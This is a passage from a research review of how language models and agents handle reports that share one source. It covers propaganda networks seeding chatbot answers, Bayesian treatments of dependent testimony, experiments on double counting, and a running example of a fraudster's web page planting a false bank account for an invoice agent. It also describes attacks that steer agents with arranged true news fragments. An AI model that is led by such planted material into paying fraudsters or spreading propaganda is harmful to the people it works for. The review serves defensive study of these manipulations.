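| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 450 | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, mostly on narrow claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
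| Miller | Claims from one Russian foundation | 3,000 | 16.6% supported or amplified the claim |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested claims in data voids | 128 per model | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions on propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives, even on questions about those narratives |

The figures differ partly because the studies count different things. The Global Disinformation Index's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, which works out to about 20% of all its answers on contested claims. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

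The choice of questions probably matters more. Greene and Shapiro's study is the best guide to what someone asking about the war in Ukraine will see, because it is by far the largest and includes ordinary questions, on which the rate was lower still. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also challenged it. But an agent looking up an obscure fact is closer to the situation the Global Disinformation Index tested. A small supplier's bank details are an extreme data void, since no newspaper will report them, and a search may return only a few fraudulent pages.

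None of these repetition rates isolates the Pravda network's effect. Its sites copy material available elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats a claim may have found it on RT or in a social media post. Citations are better evidence of the network's influence, and Greene and Shapiro found that models cite reliable news far more often than they cite Pravda sites.

### One ministry, many reports

The Global Disinformation Index gives a clear example of a chatbot identifying a shared origin. The organisation asked chatbots whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. In one response, Mistral answered yes, citing Russia's defence ministry without a caveat. Claude replied that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it couldn't find independent confirmation.

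Claude could do this because the Russian outlets named their source. Mistral also had the ministry's name, so having that information wasn't enough. In eight attempts at the same question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

Blocking known propaganda sites is simpler, but it may not remove the claim. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the claim didn't fall, although the sample was too small to show a modest effect. The list could fail because other sites had already copied the story. Microsoft's Copilot had a similar problem in 2025. After it stopped quoting Pravda sites directly, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK, The Decoder reported.

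### Which checks could an agent repeat?

| Case | What hid the shared origin | What exposed it | Could an agent with web search do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Denver | An anonymous letter and outlets in several countries | Genetic research and a KGB message in an archive | Only after others had published the findings |
| Brazilian aardvark | Newspapers that didn't credit Wikipedia | The date of the edit and its author's account | Yes, for the date |
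| Yala News | A different company name | Identical posts a few hours earlier | Yes, if both sets of posts are still online |
| Pravda network | About 150 separate domains | Shared technical features | Partly, with the right tools |
| Volnoye | Several news outlets | Each outlet cited the same ministry | Yes, and Claude did |

An agent could start by following each report's citations until it reaches a source that cites nothing. In 1985 this would have led from *Literaturnaya Gazeta* to *Patriot* and then to an anonymous letter. The agent couldn't have identified the KGB, but it would have found that the Soviet article relied on no identifiable witness.

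When an outlet doesn't name its source, dates can help trace it. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so an agent could find when the nickname was added to the coati article and check whether anyone had used it before. Most websites keep no such history, and their owners can change the date on a page.

Text matching works best when sites copy word for word, as Yala did. Shared ownership or hosting could still connect sites that reword each copy, but an invoice agent is unlikely to have the tools to check for it.

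All of these checks can find a connection more easily than they can rule one out. Suppose the invoice agent finds account 4471 on five business directories, in similarly worded listings dated the same week. A fraudster could have submitted the number to all five, but so could a supplier that really had changed banks. The agent can't tell which from the pattern, and in either case the five listings amount to one report.

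## When are two reports independent evidence?

Five directory listings would be far stronger evidence if a different person had checked each one with the supplier than if all five were copies of one submission. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how much stronger.

### Three reports or one

Two reports are conditionally independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, seeing one report tells you nothing about whether you will see the other. This has to hold both when the claim is true and when it is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the condition takes the form of two equations, where A is the claim and E1 and E2 are the reports:

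- P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A)
- P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A)

The words "once you know" matter because good sources often agree just because they are right. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of two students who each answer five out of six questions correctly. Even if they work separately, they will give the same answer at least two thirds of the time. Agreement alone is therefore a poor sign of copying, and shared mistakes are a better one.

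Suppose a company gives account 4471 a 10% chance of belonging to its supplier, and a directory listing is four times as likely to appear if the account is genuine as if it is false. One listing multiplies the odds that the account is genuine by four, from 1 to 9 (10%) to 4 to 9 (about 31%). Each further independent listing multiplies the odds by four again. A copy of the first listing leaves the odds unchanged, because it appears whenever the first listing does, whether or not the account is genuine.

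| Listings seen | If they are independent | If they are copies of the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 31% | 31% |
| Two | 64% | 31% |
| Three | 88% | 31% |

A company should be 88% confident if its three listings are independent, but only 31% confident if they are copies. If it mistakes one case for the other, its confidence will be too high or too low by 57 percentage points.

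### When a second opinion adds something

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson should side with the larger number of experts when experts disagree. His main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X is the guru and Y a follower, the evidence from both of them believing a claim splits into two factors:

- what X adds: P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)
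- what Y adds: P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru every time, so the numerator and denominator of the second ratio are both 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Even if Y only goes along with X 80% of the time, the ratio is still 1 (0.8/0.8) as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A good track record doesn't change this, since a follower who believes exactly what the guru believes is exactly as accurate as the guru.

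Source Y's agreement with source X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does, or Y may start from X's reasons but test them against objections that X never considered.

The phone call to the supplier's finance office is the first kind. Suppose the office would confirm a genuine account 95% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, regardless of what any website lists. After one listing, the company puts the probability that the account is genuine at 31%. If the office then confirms the account, that probability rises to 98%.

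In Barnett's example of the second kind, a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer but checks it, with a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If he never changes a right answer, he agrees with her every time she is right and half the time when she is wrong, a ratio of 2. A partly dependent report like this is still useful evidence. A second directory that copied the first but checked its entries this well would raise the company's 31% to 47%, while a fully independent listing would raise it to 64%.

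The checking has to be able to change the result, though. Barnett says that if we know Chad looks over Beth's answers but never alters one, his agreement adds nothing. If a directory's operators claim to verify its listings, it is reasonable to ask how many they have rejected.

Two sources can sometimes disagree and still not be independent. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is right more often than not. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns nothing from Chad's except whether he rolled a six, though Beth's answer is still useful to someone who has seen only Chad's.

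Some philosophers think a dependent opinion can still count as evidence. Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett discusses, points out that someone may judge a source reliable before copying it, and that this judgement is itself evidence. Barnett agrees but says the evidence comes from the judgement. Once we know that Chad considers Beth reliable, we learn nothing more from seeing him copy her answer. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, goes further, arguing that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady defends, with qualifications, going by the number of experts on each side. Whoever is right about human experts, many websites copy automatically, without anyone judging the source.

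Philosophers also disagree about what to assume when nobody knows how two sources are related. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we treat them as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often share influences even if neither has influenced the other. Pollock's default seems especially risky for an agent, since a fraudster can try to hide evidence of a connection from it.

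### Weak witnesses and unreliable instruments

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that several rather unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently. False witnesses could each have told any of a huge number of stories, so several would be very unlikely to pick the same one.

Agreement between independent reports is good evidence against honest mistakes. Two people who mistype an account number will rarely produce the same wrong number, so two independent listings of account 4471 nearly rule out a typing error. The listings could still be fraudulent, because accomplices have a reason to name the same account.

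Laurence BonJour later claimed that the witnesses in Lewis's example need no credibility of their own, as long as they are independent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argues that this is wrong if independence means conditional independence. A report that provides no evidence on its own has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the ratios of any number of such reports still gives 1. If anonymous pages are as likely to list a false account as a genuine one, even a thousand pages listing an account provide no evidence that it is genuine.

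Michael Huemer, who published an early version of this proof, later preferred a weaker definition of independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It requires only Goldman's condition, that the second witness be more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Under this definition, reports that are worthless individually can sometimes support the claim together, although nobody has shown that they must.

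Agreement helps only if each witness is at least slightly reliable. Olsson adds that the witnesses don't need to be fully independent. If one report has a tiny influence on another, their agreement is still evidence, though somewhat weaker.

A second reading from the same source can sometimes support a hypothesis more than a reading from a new source, as Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive reading with some fixed probability whatever the facts are. In one example, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomizer gives a positive reading 20% of the time. A first positive reading raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 65%. A second positive reading raises it to 77% if it comes from a different instrument,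 and to 80% if it comes from the same one.

The same instrument does better because a randomizer would rarely give two positive readings, so the second one suggests that the instrument works. In general, for repeated tests of the same thing, using one instrument is better than using two when the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that a randomizer gives a negative reading, is more than a half. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

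This result doesn't justify loading the same web page twice, because it assumes that a bad instrument gives a new random answer each time, while a fraudulent page gives the same account every time. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* makes a similar criticism, and the exceptions are considerably rarer in its model, where bad instruments are biased and good ones make random errors. Claveau and Grenier report that in an earlier model of Claveau's, varied sources failed to be better only when the sources were very likely to be unreliable, which may be true of anonymous websites.

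Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive reading can lower confidence. This can happen when one instrument gives positive readings on two different tests of a hypothesis, the tests are weak, and a broken instrument would usually give positive readings whether or not the hypothesis is true. For example, if a directory confirms every account anyone asks about, each confirmation should make it less convincing.

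### A jury that has seen one piece of evidence

The Condorcet jury theorem seems to support counting votes. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors are conditionally independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that real juries don't meet the second condition. Jurors all look at the same body of evidence instead of each observing the crime, and that evidence may be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene. In their model, the jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed. A larger jury gets closer to the best possible reading of that evidence, but the chance that the majority is right approaches only the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

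Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict 80% of the time, and each juror has a 70% chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. With 101 jurors, the majority will almost certainly agree with the ideal observer, so it will be right about 80% of the time. Under Condorcet's theorem, the majority of 101 independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

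In the 2004 version, Dietrich and List also prove that a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt if the standard of "no reasonable doubt" is strict enough. Similarly, if a company required 95% confidence before paying a new account and all its checks relied on one web page, adding more checkers might never justify the payment.

### When a new report contains no new information

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies these ideas to AI systems that can produce reports at almost no cost. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds another voice but no information. If Θ is the fact in question, R is the set of reports already held and Z is the new report, the definition is:

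I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that once you have R, learning Z doesn't change any probability about Θ.

The definition of an epistemic Sybil doesn't mention wording, authorship or intent, so an honest summary in fresh words can be one. A report that matches another word for word may not be, if its author found the same thing separately. Whether a report is an epistemic Sybil also depends on what the system already holds. A copy of a page adds nothing for an agent that has read the page, but it can be valuable to one that hasn't.

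Two documents can also share an evidence root for one claim but not for another. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) therefore defines roots claim by claim, since two articles might share a source for one measurement but rest on separate reporting for everything else. In the invoice note, for example, the tip has a second root in the invoice itself, but the account number's only root is the web page.

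Bara then shows that reports can't contain more information about a fact than the evidence they came from. If Y is any collection of reports generated solely from evidence E, then:

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal can't add information about what caused it. A thousand summaries of the fraudster's page can't together reveal more about who owns account 4471 than the page does.

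The word "solely" matters because a language model's output can also draw on its training. A model asked only to summarize the page might add that the bank code belongs to a country where the supplier has no office, which would be new evidence. Bara therefore treats a model's parameters as a separate possible source of evidence, which makes it harder to certify that a summary adds none.

### Why the text alone can't settle it

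Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and an agent then gets two reports of "yes" from sources that are each right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is 70%. If the sources are independent, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%.

The agent sees the same two reports in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. Bara proves that no single number can be correct for both. Even the best compromise, halfway between them at about 77%, is wrong by 7 percentage points in each case. Choosing the answer at random doesn't reduce the average error.

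The theorem even assumes that the agent knows how reliable each source is, which it usually wouldn't. The text is still of some use, since Bara accepts that similar wording can be a sign of copying. An agent that knew half of all such pairs were copies could also calculate a sensible average, about 75%, but this would be too high for the copies and too low for the independent pairs. An attacker can undermine both methods by rewording the copies and publishing more of them.

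So the agent needs information about how the reports came to exist. A record of their roots helps, but Bara warns that it can't prove independence. Two reports with different recorded roots may share a cause that nobody recorded, and someone who wants to look independent can falsify the record.

### What a second reading can add

Several reports from one source should sometimes count as more than one report. For example, the second person to read a long contract may notice a clause that the first person missed.

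Bara models this with two kinds of error. The source differs from the truth by a random amount with variance σ², and each reader adds a separate misreading with variance ν². If *m* readers report and someone averages their answers, the variance of the error is:

σ² + ν²/m

If the source's error and each reader's error have variance 1, the average of the reports has an error variance of 2 with one reader, 1.5 with two and 1.1 with ten. Adding readers brings the variance closer to 1 but never below it, because averaging reduces the readers' errors but not the source's. If each of m readers had a separate source, the variance would be 2/m, which falls towards zero as m grows.

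Re-reading a source is therefore more useful when the source is harder to read. An account number on a web page is very easy to read, so almost all of the uncertainty about 4471 is about whether the page is correct. A second reader has almost no reading errors to fix.

The same model gives a discount for related reports. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of *r*, then *m* reports are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

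m / (1 + r(m − 1))

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.9 count as 10 / (1 + 0.9 × 9), or about 1.1.

| Correlation | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between reports matters when there are many of them. If the correlation is 0.1, no number of reports can provide more evidence than ten independent ones.

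The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. Bara shows that it is exact when errors follow a normal distribution and all the reports are equally accurate and equally correlated. It is only a rough guide for a yes-or-no question such as who owns an account. By that rough estimate, ten listings with a correlation of 0.9 would raise the company's belief from 10% to about 34%, while ten independent listings would raise it above 99.99%.

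Finding *r* is harder. A statistician can estimate it from many past reports whose accuracy is known, but an agent that has just found ten unfamiliar websites has no such history. If one fraudster owns all the sites, *r* is 1, but the fraudster will try to make the sites look unrelated, as if *r* were 0.

### Bara's experiment

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of companies and estimated each company's total. The companies were fictional so that the model couldn't know the answers from its training. The memos never stated the total, so the model had to combine three figures, including a percentage and a growth rate. Each memo was also somewhat wrong about the true revenue.

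Bara then combined the estimates in two ways. The naive method treated every estimate as independent, while the other accounted for which estimates came from the same memo. Each method produced a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. Bara measured how often it did, which is called coverage.

The naive method's coverage fell from 0.940, close to the target, with one estimate of one memo to 0.263 with 32 estimates of the same memo. The extra estimates made the range much narrower but hardly more accurate, so it usually missed the true value. Coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940 for the method that allowed for the shared memo.

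To check whether the number of reports was itself the problem, Bara kept it at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the naive method, which counts reports as independent. With 16 memos, one for each estimate, the reports really were independent, and the naive method's coverage was 0.927, the same as the other method's.

The model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a shared memo, but the better method assumed that the errors in each reading were independent, so its coverage still fell short. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.719, using 100 companies that weren't in the main test. Accounting for this correlation raised coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided to try this correction after seeing the simpler method fall short, so the result is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons, but none of the correction's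 settings came from the test data.

The figure of 0.719 covers only reading errors. Two estimates of one memo also share the memo's own error. With Bara's published variances, the total correlation is about 0.81 when that error is included. By the discount formula, the 32 estimates were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. They would have been equivalent to about 2.8 if the model's reading errors had been unrelated.

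Bara's last test concerned deduplication, the common practice of merging reports that look alike. In each trial, four reports came from either one source or four, and their explanations were worded in either similar or different styles. A standard tool grouped explanations with similar meanings. Wording the explanations in different styles rather than similar ones raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four sources rather than one raised it by 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

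With a threshold tuned to balance the four conditions, the tool wrongly merged 62.2% of similarly worded pairs from different sources and wrongly separated 84.6% of differently worded pairs from the same source. No other threshold could bring both error rates below 84.6%.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well deduplication works in practice. To keep the estimates identical across conditions, Bara replaced each explanation with text from a fixed set of templates, chosen without reference to the original, so the tool was comparing text that contained no trace of the source. The test clearly illustrates the theorem, and Bara describes it as a stress test, but real copies often keep a phrase or an error that reveals the copying. The other experiments are more informative, although they too cover only one small model and one kind of document.

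### Shared models, shared searches and successful tasks

A company might try to protect itself by having three agents check the fraudster's page instead of one. If they all run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes even without communicating. In a similar example from Barnett, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One other person uses head movements, which are equally reliable, and gets a different answer. The two answers are equally likely to be right, because everyone using the first method was certain to give the same answer.

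Language models are less uniform than that, since two runs of one model can differ. At the correlation in Bara's experiment, three readings by the same model would count as about 1.14 independent readings. Using three different models should help if they make different reading mistakes, although Bara tested only one model. It would not help with a page that is false but easy to read. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) lists more things that agents may share, including a searchable document collection, a tool, and an intermediate text that another model wrote.

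Shared search results cause the same problem one step earlier. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time when they decided by majority vote. The rate was also above half when a judge model reviewed the question, even though the judge could see the original material. A judge that reads the same feed as the agents does not add independent evidence.

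An agent can also create agreement by the way it searches. If it searches for the supplier's name and "4471", the results will mostly be pages that contain both, whether or not the account is genuine. Barnett's test is whether one could have predicted the agreement, and here one could. Searching for the supplier's bank details without the number would be a better check, because it could turn up a different account. It would still not show whether the pages that list 4471 are independent.

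A successful task can also count as a report, and Goldman's ratio applies to it too. An agent that matches old invoices is a non-discriminating reflector of the note's claim about account 4471, so its successes are no further evidence for that claim, even if they raise a success counter.

Even an outcome that seems to depend on whether the account is genuine can come from the same source as the original claim. Suppose the agent pays account 4471 and then emails the supplier to ask whether the money arrived. If it took the email address from the same web page as the account number, the fraudster will receive the question and answer "yes". That reply would then be about as likely with a false account as with a genuine one. To learn anything from the reply, the agent would have to write to an address that the company had before the agent read the page.

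## Do language models notice when several reports share one source?

People often give repeated information too much weight even when it all comes from one source, which researchers call correlation neglect. Developers worry that language models have the same weakness, so some tell their models to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) traces the idea behind that instruction to research on correlation neglect in people.

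A model might not notice that two reports share a source, or it might notice and still count them as separate evidence. Better records of where account 4471 came from would help an invoice agent only in the first case.

### Reprinted news stories

News is a good place to look for double counting because newspapers reprint so much of each other's work. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles and found that 18.9% nearly matched an article from another outlet. In a sample of matching pairs, most of the real copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndicated content.

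A test of how models respond to copies used 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could check against its training. Each model read one or more short news reports of a claim and labeled the claim true or false. The table shows how many of the false claims each model labeled true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
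|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were almost their only evidence. The mistake is therefore to accept three copies much more readily than one, as Llama and phi4 did, rather than to accept a report at all. Telling these two models that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose with copies, but the rise was not statistically significant.

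Gemini Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Some increase in acceptance is reasonable, because different wording can be a sign of separate reporting, but a language model can reword a story in seconds. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from an earlier benchmark, GroupQA, in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did. When Metales and colleagues added a note that the reports were all rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell to 36%, but phi4 and Gemini Flash still accepted nearly every claim.

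Gemini Pro's 0% in the last column looks too low. Three copies of a report are at least as strong evidence as one, and Gemini Pro accepted 64% of claims with one report. It also rejected all the true claims that came with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources. But part of this seems to come from the forced choice between true and false. When Gemini Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims with one report and all of the claims with labelled copies, which is much more consistent.

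Some results also suggest that repetition can make models less likely to accept a claim. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. When the three identical reports were attributed to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro, perhaps because rival newsrooms rarely publish the same words. A fraudster can avoid this effect by rewording each copy. All four models are well behind the current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a new model would behave.

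### Removing copies before the model reads them

A system could remove the copies instead of relying on the model to discount them. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a model that keeps learning from the news. An attacker published each lie once and then added ten copies. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three reports.

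Requiring two separate groups of matching reports did better, but it still let in 57% of the copied lies. The simulated copy detector caught 92% of copies, so its chance of missing at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. An attacker can therefore beat this rule by sending more copies.

Letting a model judge each claim after showing it only one report from each group worked better. A missed copy then adds one more report to the model's evidence but doesn't by itself determine the verdict. The method cut the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points across the four models, while the share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

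This depends on finding the copies, however. Standard text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. Metales and colleagues then counted the names, dates and figures in a later report that were missing from the earlier one, since a rewrite usually adds few new ones. This method caught 91% of phi4's ordinary rewrites and 74% of those where phi4 was told to invent extra details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the pairs that journalists had written from the same agency story or press release, because the journalists had added details of their own.

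The method would probably do badly on bank details for the opposite reason. A directory listing contains little besides a company's name, address and account number, so two genuine listings made separately would look like copies.

### Spotting a shared source but counting it twice

Medical research provides a harder test because one clinical trial can produce several quite different papers. Krishna and colleagues gave models a claim, such as "the drug erenumab reduces migraines", and the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

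In one task, GPT-5.5 received both new papers and had to pick the one from an independent trial. It chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. In another task, it received only one of the new papers, with no memory of its earlier answers, and had to assess the combined evidence. When that paper came from the same trial as the earlier one, GPT-5.5 marked it as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts.

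In 45 control attempts, where GPT-5.5 received either an exact repeat or no new material, it never treated the evidence as having grown. It erred by treating a new paper as a new study.

The contrast may come from how the tasks are worded. Asking which of two papers is independent prompts the model to compare their origins. Asking for an overall assessment doesn't, so GPT-5.5 may not have checked. If so, the problem should be fairly easy to fix. On two further medical claims, GPT-5.5 over-credited the same trial in four of five attempts. The errors disappeared when Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5 still gave full credit to the papers that really were independent.

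The small open model Qwen3-4B didn't improve when the prompt stated how the papers were related. It still marked the same-trial paper as independent corroboration, which is a clearer case of a model failing to use information in its prompt. The repeated attempts used identical inputs, so the evidence comes from only a handful of medical claims.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* shows the same gap more broadly. The study gave twelve models answers proposed by an outside source and measured, in separate trials, whether a model could tell that an answer was wrong and whether it used that answer anyway. On one set of logic problems, models used 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In Kwon's access test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much the same within single responses. An agent that can detect a shared source may still need a rule that requires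 it to act on the finding.

The models were also more easily persuaded by answers they might have given themselves, including their own typical mistakes. This is a problem when two agents running on the same model check each other, because each tends to make the mistakes the other finds most convincing.

Repeated messages in those trials had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This doesn't show that the models were sensibly discounting repetition, because a model could respond that way to any two messages that agree, whether or not they share a source. A test of whether a model discounts correctly needs to vary how closely the reports are related and compare the model's answer with the right one.

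### Models that get the weights right

Shao and colleagues built such a test. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that gave three reports each. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other, from 0, where their errors were independent, to 1, where they always agreed. The prompt gave the models all these numbers, so every problem had an exact solution.

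All but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to reports that agreed. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table compares the number of independent reports they should count as with the number Haiku counted them as.

| Dependence between reports | Correct weight | Haiku's weight | Change in Haiku's error when told to count each source once |
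|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | −0.030 |

In the bottom row, the three reports should count as exactly one, but Haiku counted them as nearly three. Of two open models, Qwen2.5-32B gave them a weight of 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B a weight of 5.5. The small model GPT-6 Luna instead moved too little from its starting estimate, whatever the reports contained.

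Bara's discount formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows, so it is a little too generous to yes-or-no reports like these.

The last column shows why "count each source once" is risky advice. The instruction told a model to use only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the reports were close to copies but hurt it when they were independent, because it then discarded two thirds of the evidence. The instruction hurt Opus and Sol even more, because they had been right without it and followed it exactly. When the reports were independent, their average squared error rose by 0.044, about a third of the error that even perfect reasoning couldn't avoid.

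The models did almost no worse with a gentler note that a copy adds nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. The largest loss in any of the four commercial models was 0.0002. But when the reports were copies, the note helped Haiku less than the strict instruction did, so Shao and colleagues recommend testing an instruction on each model before adopting it.

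Agents rarely get a number for how dependent their sources are, so in a follow-up the researchers described the dependence in words. Opus matched the full-information answer in 32% of problems and Sol in 44%, though no model could have worked out the exact figure from the description. Both still gave agreeing reports less weight as the dependence rose. So the newest models seem able to discount reports that share a source when they know about the dependence. The invoice agent, however, isn't told that its note and the database entry came from the same page.

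### Five agents and one feed

Agents can also agree because they draw the same unsupported conclusion from the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, an attacker selects true fragments of news and arranges them into a series of posts that suggest a claim without ever stating it.

For example, one set of posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café described hostages at the windows and mentioned 13 people. None of the posts said that all 13 were hostages, but three of five agents concluded that there were 13 hostages. A judge model that reviewed the posts and the agents' reasoning agreed with that conclusion.

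The experiment covered 1,090 rumours from six news events. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours, and majority votes and judges still accepted more than half. No single post established the target claims, but some of them may have been true, so these rates measure unsupported belief rather than false belief.

Tracing sources wouldn't be enough to catch an unsupported conclusion drawn from accurate posts, because each post can be traced to a real report. The invoice agent might read that its supplier has moved to a new bank and, elsewhere, that account 4471 is held at that bank. Both statements could be true even if the account belonged to someone else. If five agents all concluded that it was the supplier's, they would be making the same guess, with no report to confirm it.

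A proposed monitor checks whether any single post directly supports the claim and warns the agent if none does. In a test that mixed rumours with claims the posts did support, the monitor raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Judges sometimes help too, as in a case about the 2014 shooting in Ottawa where the judge rejected a rumour that four of five agents accepted.

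### How an agent's memory echoes itself

An agent can also create the repetition itself by writing new notes that repeat old ones. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) call the result Memory Echo, the extra space an old claim gains in an agent's search results through repeated processing, without new independent evidence.

They planted an old, wrong answer to each of 190 questions and compared three histories. In the first, the agent only stored the answer once. In the second, it stored it once and then retrieved it six times without writing anything. In the third, it stored it once, retrieved it six times, and wrote a new note after each retrieval. They then added the same verified correction to all three histories.

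| | Stored once, or only read | Written back six times |
|---|---|---|
| Share of search results taken up by the old claim, before the correction | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Final answers that repeated the old claim | 0% | 20% to 23% |
| Final answers that were correct | 98% | 64% to 68% |

The ranges cover four memory systems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the answers. The share in the top row gives more weight to higher-ranked results and to notes that closely match the original claim. Reading a note six times did no harm, so the harm came from the new notes. They kept filling much of the search results after the writing stopped, and the old claim's share stayed at about two thirds over 30 further searches.

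Li and colleagues took the planted answers from other questions, so many of them made no sense. For example, when the question was where someone had moved from, the correct answer was Sweden and the planted answer was "abstract art". A plausible wrong answer, such as another bank account, would probably mislead an agent more often. But the test forced the agent to write six copies, so it doesn't show how often a working agent would do that. MemoryDojo's results suggest that it isn't rare, at least with A-MEM.

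Li and colleagues' remedy groups notes that descend from the same source into a family and shows the model only one note from each family. If a verified correction has replaced a family, the method leaves out the whole family, gives the model the correction instead, and checks the model's answer against it. The full method raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% and Kimi K2.6's from 78.2% to 91.6%.

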